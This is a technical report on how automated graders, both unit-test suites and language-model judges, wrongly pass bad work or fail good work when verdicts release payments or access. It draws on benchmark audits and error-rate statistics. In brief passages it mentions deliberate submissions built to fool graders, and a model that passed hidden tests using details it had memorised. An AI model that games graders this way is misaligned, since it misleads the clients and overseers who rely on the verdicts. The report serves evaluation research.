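# Reliability of model-based graders and test-based graders when grades decide money or access

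## Graders, gates and the two kinds of error

Open-ended work, such as software, a financial model, a mathematical proof or a reply to an angry customer, can take many acceptable forms. No answer key lists them all, so someone or something has to judge whether each *submission* (a piece of work by a person or an AI system) is good enough. Automated graders now do much of this. A *test-based grader* is a program that runs fixed checks on a submission or its results and returns pass or fail. A *model-based grader* is a language model that reads the submission, usually with a *rubric* (a written list of criteria), and returns a verdict or a score.

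Model-based and test-based graders both sometimes pass bad work (a *false pass*) and sometimes fail good work (a *false failure*). A team that grades thousands of submissions to track the progress of its own software can tolerate a fair number of both errors if it knows roughly how many there are. But when a single pass releases a payment, a professional qualification or a permission, each error harms someone in particular. For example, a client may pay for software that does not work, or a contractor may not be paid for software that does.

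### From specification to payment

Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds customers twice when they click the refund button twice. The owner offers $500 for a fix and writes a specification, which says that a customer gets one refund however many times they click and that the rest of the checkout works as before. A contractor, who may be a person or an AI agent (a language model that works through a task on its own using tools), submits a change to the code. A grader examines the change and returns a verdict. A rule called a *gate* then turns the verdict into a consequence. If the change passes, the contractor gets the $500, and if it fails, the money goes back to the owner. The same process applies when the verdict decides a licence to practise or access to a live database instead of a payment.

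*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paid jobs on the Ethereum blockchain, defines such a gate as rules that a program, the contract, can enforce. The client puts the money into escrow and the provider submits the work. Only the evaluator, who may be the client, an outsider or another program with its own checks, can then mark the job complete, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone may trigger a refund. The draft permits no other moves, so completion and rejection are final. The contract receives only a short reference to the work, such as a hash (a digital fingerprint of a file), and never opens the work itself. The quality of the work therefore affects payment only through the evaluator's verdict. Crapis and colleagues also recommend recording the outcome in a register of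 reputations, where a completed job counts in the provider's favour, so one verdict can affect the provider well beyond that job.

A task's specification can cause grading errors before any grader runs. The shop owner's specification doesn't say whether a second click should produce an error message or have no effect, so two honest reviewers could disagree about a submission that shows the message. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, says a task is well specified when two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict. Its example of a poorly specified task comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises for AI agents. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

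### What each kind of grader examines

Anthropic sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human. The code-based graders are the test-based graders defined above. The distinction between the record of what an agent did and the outcome, meaning the resulting state of the world, applies to all three. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

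The most common test-based grader for software is a set of unit tests. Each runs a small piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. For the refund repair, a unit test might send two refund requests a tenth of a second apart and check that the program issues exactly one refund. Other tests would confirm that ordinary purchases still go through. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before.

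A second kind of test ignores the code and inspects the final state of the system. For example, it might check that the database holds one refund record for the order and that the customer's balance is right. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that benchmarks inspect the state of their test environments with privileges that a grader in ordinary use may not have. The shop owner can look in the shop's database, but an outside evaluator may not be able to.

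Proof checkers are the strictest test-based graders. They take a proof written in a formal language and confirm that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and earlier steps. A pass leaves very little doubt about the proof, but somebody still has to read the formal statement and judge whether it is the theorem that people had in mind. Tests in general have the same limit. Wang and colleagues write that the verdict from a check on a running program covers only the properties that the check examines. Within those properties, test-based graders are fast, cheap to run and repeatable. Their characteristic weakness, according to Anthropic, is that they can reject valid variations. For example, a test that looks for a particular error message after the second click will fail a contractor who solved the problem by disabling the button.

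A model-based grader can handle the disabled button because it can read the change and work out what it does. It may use a rubric with separate criteria, such as "two simultaneous requests produce one refund" and "the change follows the project's conventions". It may also compare the submission with a solution known to be good. Some setups compare two submissions or take the consensus of several models. Anthropic describes such graders as flexible and able to capture nuance, but says they cost more than code-based graders, can give different verdicts on the same work, and need calibration against human graders before their accuracy can be trusted.

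Model-based graders differ a good deal in what they can examine. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on investment-banking tasks. AI agents had produced spreadsheets, slides and documents, which were graded against rubrics of about a hundred criteria per task. AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's actions and never opens the files. Archipelago reads text extracted from the files that changed. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a planned sequence of steps to locate and read files. Gandalf, the researchers' own design, runs inside the environment where the agent worked, opens the files in their native formats and runs code on them, but cannot alter anything it grades.

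The second and fourth designs had similar error rates on the banking files. Archipelago gave the wrong verdict on 10.3% of criteria and Gandalf on 9.2%. The researchers then tried both on personal-assistant tasks, where a criterion might depend on whether the agent had sent a message or created a calendar entry. Archipelago was wrong on 21.8% of these criteria and Gandalf on 5.3%. The comparison is between whole systems, so it cannot isolate the effect of access, but it fits the expectation that a grader reading a snapshot of files will do badly on questions the files do not answer. Someone who is told that "an AI model" grades the refund repair therefore learns rather little unless they also know whether the model examines the contractor's description of the change, the change itself, or how the shop behaves with the change installed.

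Human graders are the third kind. They include specialists who review each submission, crowds of less expert raters, and staff who spot-check a sample. Anthropic treats their judgement as the standard for calibrating model-based graders, but says that they are expensive and slow, and that it is difficult to find enough experts. It advises using tests wherever possible, models where tests can't do the job, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. That advice is for teams developing AI products, where a mistaken verdict wastes some engineering time, so it does not settle how much human review is needed when a grade decides a payment.

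### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Counting a grader's mistakes requires a judgement to treat as correct, called the *reference standard*, which is usually the verdict of experts. Work the reference standard accepts is "good" and work it rejects is "bad". A grader that returns pass or fail can then produce four outcomes.

| | Good work | Bad work |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | true pass | false pass |
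| **Grader fails it** | false failure | true failure |

Each column gives one error rate. The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad submissions that the grader passes, and the *false-failure rate* is the share of good submissions that it fails. In medical terms, sensitivity is 1 minus the false-failure rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-pass rate. Two other numbers matter for a gate. The *base rate* is the share of all submissions that are good. The *precision of a pass* is the share of passed submissions that are good. It comes from the top row, so it depends on both columns.

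Papers often use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they differ on which outcome counts as positive, so readers should check each paper's usage. Dücker and colleagues count an unmet criterion as the positive case, so their false positive is what this report calls a false failure. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers to questions about statutes, the positive case is a correct answer, so a false positive is a false pass.

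*Beyond Case Law* compares a model-based grader with human raters on answers written by the language model GPT-4o. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. Only the grader accepted 0.9%, and only the human raters accepted 10.8%. The human raters therefore accepted 72% in total and rejected 28%. Measured against their judgments, the grader's false-pass rate was about 3% (0.9 out of 28) and its false-failure rate was 15% (10.8 out of 72). The human raters also accepted 98.6% of the answers the grader passed. The grader was strict, and some of its false failures were answers that were factually consistent with the official one but left out details, which the human raters allowed.

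Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, combines the two rates into one number. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed it for diagnostic tests in 1950. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0. A grader that fails everything also gets 0, as does one that tosses a coin, on average. A perfect grader gets 1, and a negative value means that the grader passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. For the statute answers, J is 0.85 + 0.97 − 1, or 0.82. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure, multiplied by 100, to score test-based graders that AI agents wrote for 222 tasks. Across 19 models in a common setup, the scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1.

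Two graders with nearly the same J can behave very differently at a gate. Dücker and colleagues ran Gandalf with several underlying models and published the counts of each error on the 2,464 banking criteria, of which human judges had found 1,633 met and 831 unmet. If each criterion is treated as a small submission, Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a false-pass rate of about 14% and a false-failure rate of about 7%, for a J of 0.79. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol has rates of about 3% and 16%, for a J of 0.81. A client paying on acceptance would much prefer the second grader, and a contractor would much prefer the first. The right choice for the gate depends on how much harm each error does, but J by definition weights both errors equally.

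The four-cell table also assumes that a verdict arrives. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent plans a software task, a second carries it out, and a third, the verifier, issues the final verdict, while a separate script runs fixed checks on the result. When the script rejected the work and the verifier returned a verdict, that verdict was a pass 49.4% of the time. But in 942 further cases the verifier returned nothing. If these missing verdicts count as fails, the false-pass rate drops to 22.3%. Both figures accurately describe the same runs, so a gate needs a rule for missing verdicts. *ERC-8183*, for example, refunds the client when a job expires.

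### The same grader with more good work or less

A hypothetical grader for refund repairs and similar jobs passes 95% of good work and fails 80% of bad work. Its false-failure rate is 5%, its false-pass rate is 20%, and its J is 0.75. It grades two batches of 1,000 submissions, one from contractors who mostly know their trade, with 800 good submissions, and one from an open call, with only 200.

| | 800 good, 200 bad | 200 good, 800 bad |
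|---|---|---|
| Good work passed | 760 | 190 |
| Bad work passed | 40 | 160 |
| Good work failed | 40 | 10 |
| Bad work failed | 160 | 640 |
| Precision of a pass | 95% | 54% |
| Agreement with experts | 92% | 83% |
| Agreement if it passed everything | 80% | 20% |

The grader is the same in both columns. Among skilled contractors, 760 of 800 passes are deserved, so the client can mostly trust a pass. In the open call, only 190 of 350 passes are deserved, and nearly half of the payments go to work that experts would reject. Fails are more reliable in the open call, where 10 of 650 are undeserved, compared with 40 of 200 among skilled contractors.

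The general formula follows from the table. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of good work that passes and *f* for the false-pass rate:

precision of a pass = *b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The relation is easier to see in odds. Before grading, the odds that a submission is good are *b* to 1 − *b*. A pass multiplies those odds by *s* ÷ *f*, which for this grader is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. This multiplier is the same for every submission, so the chance that a passed submission is good depends on the starting odds. Odds of 4 to 1 become 19 to 1, or 95%, and odds of 1 to 4 become about 1.2 to 1, or 54%.

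When most submissions are bad, precision depends mainly on how often the grader passes bad work, so reducing false passes helps more than reducing false failures. In the open call, a grader that never failed good work would pass 200 good submissions and 160 bad ones, raising precision only from 54% to 56%. To bring precision back to 95% by reducing false passes instead, the false-pass rate would have to fall from 20% to 1.25%. In *TeamBench*, Kim and colleagues found that verifiers passed 49.4% of bad submissions. If a quarter of submissions were good and a verifier with that false-pass rate passed all of them, only 40% of its passes would be deserved.

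These calculations assume that error rates stay fixed while the mix of submissions changes. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) lists this assumption among the limits of its own analysis, since a model-based grader may, for example, favour output from related models. An open call may also attract different kinds of bad work from those skilled contractors produce, and these may be easier or harder to catch. Error rates measured on one pool of submissions may therefore not apply to another, which is one reason to estimate them on samples of the work that the gate will receive.

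### Why agreement with experts misleads

The most common way to advertise a grader is to report how often it agrees with experts. In the first pool above, the grader agrees with them on 920 of 1,000 submissions, or 92%, but a grader that passed everything would agree with them on 80%. In the second pool, the same grader's agreement falls to 83%, and a grader that failed everything would reach 80%. Neither agreement rate shows that the grader passes a fifth of the bad work.

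The published datasets have the same property. On the banking criteria, a grader that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time, which Dücker and colleagues note when explaining why they use a different measure. *VerifierBench* has the opposite imbalance, with 3,427 of its 4,993 test cases invalid, so a grader that rejected everything would be right on 69% of them. An agreement rate means little without knowing what a constant verdict would score on the same data.

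Choosing a grader by agreement can also lead a team to the wrong one. Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describe two model-based graders that checked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated policy. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. A team choosing by agreement would take judge B, which matches the correct labels 90% of the time against 85% for judge A, even though it misses 43% of the violations and judge A misses only 24%. A judge that flagged nothing would have had higher agreement than either, at 92%. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

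The same researchers explain why J suits their purpose of comparing AI models by how often each does well. The share of work that a grader passes is *s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*), so the difference in pass rates between two pools is the difference in their base rates multiplied by *s* − *f*, which is J. For example, the base rates of the two pools of refund repairs differ by 60 points. The grader passes 80% of one pool and 35% of the other, and that gap of 45 points is 0.75 times 60. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a grader by balanced accuracy (J rescaled so that a coin flip scores one half) found the best grader 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain agreement. The argument is sound for comparing averages, but a gate acts on individual verdicts, so its operator needs to know the two error rates separately, as well as the base rate.

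Cohen's kappa, which many studies report, is a partial remedy. It discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each passes work, so a grader that passes everything scores 0. But kappa also depends on the mix, and for the refund grader it is 0.75 in the first pool and 0.59 in the second. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring directly how often a grader accepts the errors that workers actually make, because a grader with high overall accuracy can still accept a large share of them.

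### Good according to whom

All of these rates treat the reference standard as correct, but it is itself a judgement. Two practising investment bankers independently judged the banking criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other verdicts where necessary. A different senior reviewer might have settled some of the disagreements differently, which would have slightly changed the graders' error rates.

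Combining several experts' ratings into one label hides this sort of disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines three software-engineering benchmarks in which models had graded code summaries, commit messages and the readability of code. It groups the items by how much the human raters agreed, and compares the model with one human rater held out from the panel. Overall, the best model-based graders from the original studies scored below that human baseline. GPT-4-turbo appeared to have an advantage in judging the content of code summaries that divided the raters, but a control using only human ratings reproduced it, so at least part of the advantage came from pooling ratings and selecting contested items.

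How strictly markers read an answer key can matter as much as who wrote it. *Theoria* (2026) tests a method that acts as a kind of gate, certifying only some answers to expert-level questions. Two language models marked the results against the key and agreed on 184 of 185 problems. By their strict marking, 96 of the 105 certified answers were correct, a precision of 91.4%. The other nine differed from the key in convention, extraction or interpretation. A lenient adjudication accepted all nine as defensible, which raises the precision to 100%, and the close agreement between the two markers does not show which figure is right.

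Sometimes the reference is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in automated checking, collects examples. In one study, 16.4% of the model answers marked wrong were in fact correct, but the answer key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed. Wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, and 62% of a sample of database-query problems had annotation errors. Before using the graders from their source benchmarks as a reference, Yin and colleagues audited them and dropped 45 of 267 tasks because the graders were faulty.

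One grader can serve as another's reference standard. In *TeamBench* the reference is a script, so when a verifier passes work that the script rejects, the script could be wrong. Kim and colleagues found a false-pass rate of 38.7% on an audited subset of their tasks, compared with 49.4% in the main experiment, so bad tasks do not explain most of the false passes.

Correcting a reference standard is slow. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, each task contributor read the records and output files from three attempts by the model GPT-6 Astra and wrote a report on where and why the model had failed. A second group of reviewers then checked the reports against the same records. They found that the grader had failed some attempts that delivered correct results.

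## How tests pass bad work and fail good work

A test suite grades work in a fixed series of steps. For the refund repair, the grading program first builds a fresh copy of the shop's software in an isolated environment, with particular versions of the database and other components, and installs the contractor's change. It then runs the tests, each of which compares a result with the value the test's author expected. A program called a test runner writes the results to a log, and another program reads the log and marks each test as passed, failed or skipped. Finally, a rule combines the marks into one verdict, usually passing the submission only if every required test passed.

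Any of these steps can go wrong. The tests may omit the one case where the change fails, or they may accept only one of several correct values. The environment may fail partway through the run, or the program that reads the log may misread it.

When a submission must pass every test, a bad one passes only if every test misses its faults, but a good one fails if a single test rejects it. Suppose each test has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a good submission, independently of the other tests. A suite of twenty tests would then fail about 33% of good work, since 0.98 to the twentieth power is about 0.67. Tests by one author tend to share assumptions, so the real figure would probably be lower. Even so, adding tests can raise the false-failure rate while lowering the false-pass rate.

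### Faults that no test looks for

The simplest cause of false passes is that the tests cover too few of the situations that matter. Suppose the only test of the refund repair sends two requests a tenth of a second apart, and the contractor's change ignores repeat requests made within one second of the first. The change passes, but a customer who waits three seconds and clicks again still gets two refunds.

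Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, estimated how much bad work passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They took patches (proposed changes to code) that the 30 best AI agents had submitted and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They then added tests that ran parts of the code the original tests never reached, and tests designed to reject plausible but wrong patches that they had generated. The strengthened suites rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. If all of those rejections were correct, at most about 80% of the patches that passed the original tests were correct. Some of the rejections may be wrong, though, because stricter tests can also reject good patches.

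Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced one false pass. Django, a framework for building websites, has a component that prints progress messages. The task was to make its "flush" command work, so that a program could display waiting messages immediately. The official test printed a message, called flush, printed another message, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. An agent built on a small Qwen model changed the component so that every printed message triggered a flush, but left the flush command itself ineffective. The test detected the automatic flushes, so the patch passed. The patch also caused a crash with some outputs that had worked before, yet it passed every official check Gao ran. This case shows how such an error can happen, but a single case can't establish how often it does.

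Some tests compare little or nothing with an expected value. A test might run the refund code and confirm only that the program does not crash, so a change that refunds nobody would pass. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined test files that AI coding agents had added to software projects. Depending on the agent, 18% to 67% of new test files had strong checks of the program's behaviour. Strong checks were rarer in patches that added a feature (18.2%) than in patches that fixed a bug (25.6%).

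Some qualities matter to the client but don't affect any result that a test compares. For example, a contractor might fix a bug that issues double refunds by pasting the same forty lines into six files. Every test would pass, but the next developer to change the refund rules would have to find and edit all six copies.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgments of the people who maintain the code. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

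Maintainers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjustment assumes that the noise affects human and AI patches in the same proportion.

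Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Better tests could in principle have caught these functional faults. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The mix of faults varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, poor code quality was the only fault in many patches that would earlier have failed the tests.

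If a patch passes the tests but a maintainer rejects it for style, whether it counts as a false pass depends on the reference standard. A shop owner who asked only for correct refunds has got them even if the code is untidy, but a project whose volunteers will maintain the code for years has good reason to refuse it. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a patch was good if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, and the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores. Objections to minor details are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

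The agents in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may be different for current agents. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they usually have.

METR has much less evidence about false failures. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 reported problems, and found that valid work had been failed on only one problem. METR did not pick these patches at random, and even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

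### Requirements that the task never stated

Larger audits of the same benchmark found many more tests that could fail good work. One common cause is a requirement that appears in the tests but not in the task. Suppose the shop owner's tests check for the line "duplicate refund blocked" in the shop's log. The specification never mentions the log, so a contractor whose code stops the double refunds but doesn't log that line fails.

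OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description didn't mention.

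For example, one task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, so that the diagrams show certain type labels. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. A patch that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another task, the original developer fixed three problems with one change, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

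These faults come from how the benchmark was made. The original developers wrote its tests alongside their own fix to confirm that it worked, not to judge other people's solutions. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that how often the problem occurs appears to depend on how the task descriptions and tests were paired. In benchmarks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, a third or more of the tasks had tests that relied on unstated details. Almost no tasks had such tests in benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests.

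Ding also studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger software tasks. Parts of the software whose tests depended on an unstated name or file path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without such a dependency. A client who commissions work can prevent this with fairly little work by checking every condition in the tests against the specification before anyone starts, and adding whatever the specification is missing.

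### One expected form of answer

A test can also be too strict about something the task does mention. For example, if a test expects the shop's software to report the refunded amount as "40.00", a contractor whose change makes it report "40" fails, even though the software refunds the right amount.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a real Django task, which was to stop a date field from crashing when a user submits an enormous number as the year. The test accepts only a fix that returns the text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

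Aggarwal and Hu searched SWE-bench Verified for over-strict tests by giving two language models each task's description and tests and asking whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models predicted that some correct fix would fail. On tasks with known labels, this method flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. Across the whole benchmark, it flagged 117 of 500 tasks, or 23%. On average, the 30 best agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

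The flagged tasks may be harder, so a low success rate on them does not prove that the failed patches were good. To check, the researchers had a model loosen the flagged tests, removing only checks on details that the description left open. They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. As a control, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed too. Most of the control passes came from five tasks, and in four of these, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Loosening a test evidently lets some bad work through, so the 61% cannot be read as the share of good patches. If every patch that passed the loosened flagged tests were good, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

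METR's one wrongly failed problem in 27 is compatible with these findings. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. Aggarwal and Hu counted tasks on which some correct fix would fail, even though few agents may write that fix. For example, on four tasks they had labelled as sound, both judges found a detail that the description did not specify. Nearly all the top agents happened to make the choice the tests required, so the over-strict tests wrongly failed few of them.

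Over-strict tests also favour submitters who already know the expected detail. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes. Similarly, two contractors could submit equally good repairs and get opposite verdicts because only one had seen the original fix.

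### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In response, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. In July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and retracted the recommendation.

The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, running tests and checking whether nearby code resolved apparent ambiguities. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each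 task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

The faults fell into four main categories:

- overly strict tests, which enforce details of a solution that the task does not specify
- underspecified tasks, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete work passes
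- misleading tasks, whose instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions contradicted its hidden test. The task, from the OpenLibrary project, asked for a single space, but the test required two, so a submission that followed the instructions failed.

Three of the four categories mainly cause false failures, and only low coverage mainly causes false passes. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review chose it in 4.1%. An independent audit, however, identified lenient tests as a leading problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reported on 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task asks that users be able to register with an invitation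 and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

The two audits chose their tasks differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's reviewers looked only at tasks flagged by a filter that relied partly on records of failed attempts. That filter could miss tests that pass bad work, because a false pass looks like success. The post's author used a random sample instead. However, the post relied heavily on the model Claude for its analysis, while OpenAI assigned five engineers to each task.

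The same post describes a test that requires a wrong answer. The developers of a project called flipt had mistakenly programmed the rule "is not one of" to behave like "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark uses tests copied from before the correction. A submission passes those tests only if it returns "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain 3, so a correct implementation fails.

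Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% has passed some broken ones. If the engineers' figure of 34.1% is right, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be false, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered the unstated detail.

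### Faulty test machinery

Fair tests can fail good work when the equipment running them breaks down. Suppose the grading computer runs out of memory while checking the refund repair, and the shop's database shuts down. The remaining tests can't connect to the database, so the test runner records them as failed, and the contractor isn't paid for a repair that works.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares Terminal-Bench scores from setups with different amounts of computing resources. Changing only the resources moved scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models.

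Faulty grading code can also pass bad work. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines the scoring function of τ-bench, in which AI agents handle customer-service requests by changing records in a database. The function records the state the agent left, resets the database, carries out a reference solution and compares the two results. It never restores the agent's version of the database. This does not affect the first verdict, but Chen's own evaluation program scored each session again after it had ended, and so in effect compared the reference solution with itself.

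The program marked the database correct in 4,194 of 4,320 sessions. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, that number fell to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points, enough to change which agent ranked first. Others had already reported that the function altered the database, but its effect on later scoring was easy to miss because each verdict looked normal on its own. Chen points out that people rarely test a benchmark's scoring function because they treat it as the definition of success.

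### Tests that models write

Writing tests by hand for every job is expensive, so a client may ask a language model to write them. *VerifierBench*, which Yin and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how well this works. For each of its 222 tasks, an AI agent wrote a grader, using the same instructions and working environment as someone doing the task. The researchers then ran the grader on hidden cases. The good cases were a reference solution for each task and 1,344 valid variations, some with different formatting and some with a different method. The bad cases included unfinished work, near misses, changes that broke something else, and deliberate attempts to fool the grader.

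All 19 models wrote graders that were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. Depending on the model, the graders accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. The acceptance rate for valid solutions averaged 79.2% when the grader only had to check which commands an agent had issued, 40.2% for changes to code, and 27.7% when the grader had to judge an agent's interactions or the state in which it left a system.

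Graders accepted two thirds of good submissions, and whether one passed depended mostly on which task it was for. In the detailed records, which cover nine of the models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false failures came from graders that rejected every case for their task, good or bad. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 graders rejected everything. It follows from the published totals that the remaining graders accepted more than 90% of valid solutions.

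Because a solution must pass every check, a single check that requires something unnecessary, or forbids something that all valid solutions contain, can fail them all. In one banking task, the agent under test had to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. The grader rejected any submission that used operations outside a permitted list. The list left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed and all nine valid solutions used. In a retail task, a grader had to recognise three office items, but its keyword list left out one of them, headphones. It found only two items in each of the nine valid solutions and failed them all.

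The agents had tested their graders before submitting them, so Yin and colleagues examined 16 graders with unjustified checks to find out why this testing had not exposed the mistakes. In eight cases, the agent had tested its grader only on solutions that the unjustified check allowed. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a repair may change only certain files will write a sample repair that changes only those files, and the sample will pass. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its grader without ever seeing it accept a complete valid solution. The researchers chose these graders because they had failed, so the even split does not show how common each mistake is.

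A grader that rejects most valid work can look excellent to a client who checks only its false-pass rate. On the tasks that involved interactions or the state of a system, the graders written by GPT-5.6 Sol passed none of the deliberate attempts to fool them, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. A client can detect a grader that rejects everything by running it on one solution known to be good. To find narrower mistakes, the client also needs good solutions that differ from one another in ways the task allows.

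### The same wrong verdict every time

To audit the source benchmarks' own graders, Yin and colleagues applied six checks:

1. Run the grader on every case and compare its verdict with the label that the researchers gave the case when they made it.
2. Run it again from the same starting point and confirm that the verdict does not change.
3. Link each recorded verdict to the exact versions of the case and the grader that produced it.
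4. Confirm that no two cases look identical to the grader but carry opposite labels.
5. Confirm that the cases would expose a grader that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. Deliberately damage one of the grader's checks and confirm that the verdict on at least one case changes.

When a grader and a label disagreed, the researchers went back to the task's requirements to see which was wrong. Passing all six checks does not guarantee that every label is right, because a label and a grader can share a mistake.

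The 45 tasks that failed the audit included all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the program that read the test log counted skipped tests as passes. Another grader opened a web page in a browser to check for a warning, and if the browser failed to start, it counted the lack of a warning as success. Three SWE-bench tasks had errors in how the grader read its log or handled an empty report. In five tasks from a benchmark of software commands, the answer key conflicted with the task's rules about which details a submission could leave out.

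Only one of the 45 tasks failed because its grader gave different verdicts on the same case. Running a grader twice is the easiest way to check it, but would have missed most of these faults. A program that counts a skipped test as a pass does so on every run, and a test that requires two spaces rejects one space every time.

Test-based graders have the advantage of repeatability, since two contractors who submit the same change should get the same verdict. But this also means that repeating the tests does not average out their errors. A contractor whose good repair fails because of an unstated requirement will fail again on resubmitting it, and so will everyone else who made the same reasonable choice. If the shop owner runs the suite ten times on the change that ignores repeated refund requests for only one second, the change will pass every time, and a customer who clicks again after three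 seconds will still get two refunds.

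## How model-based graders pass bad work and fail good work

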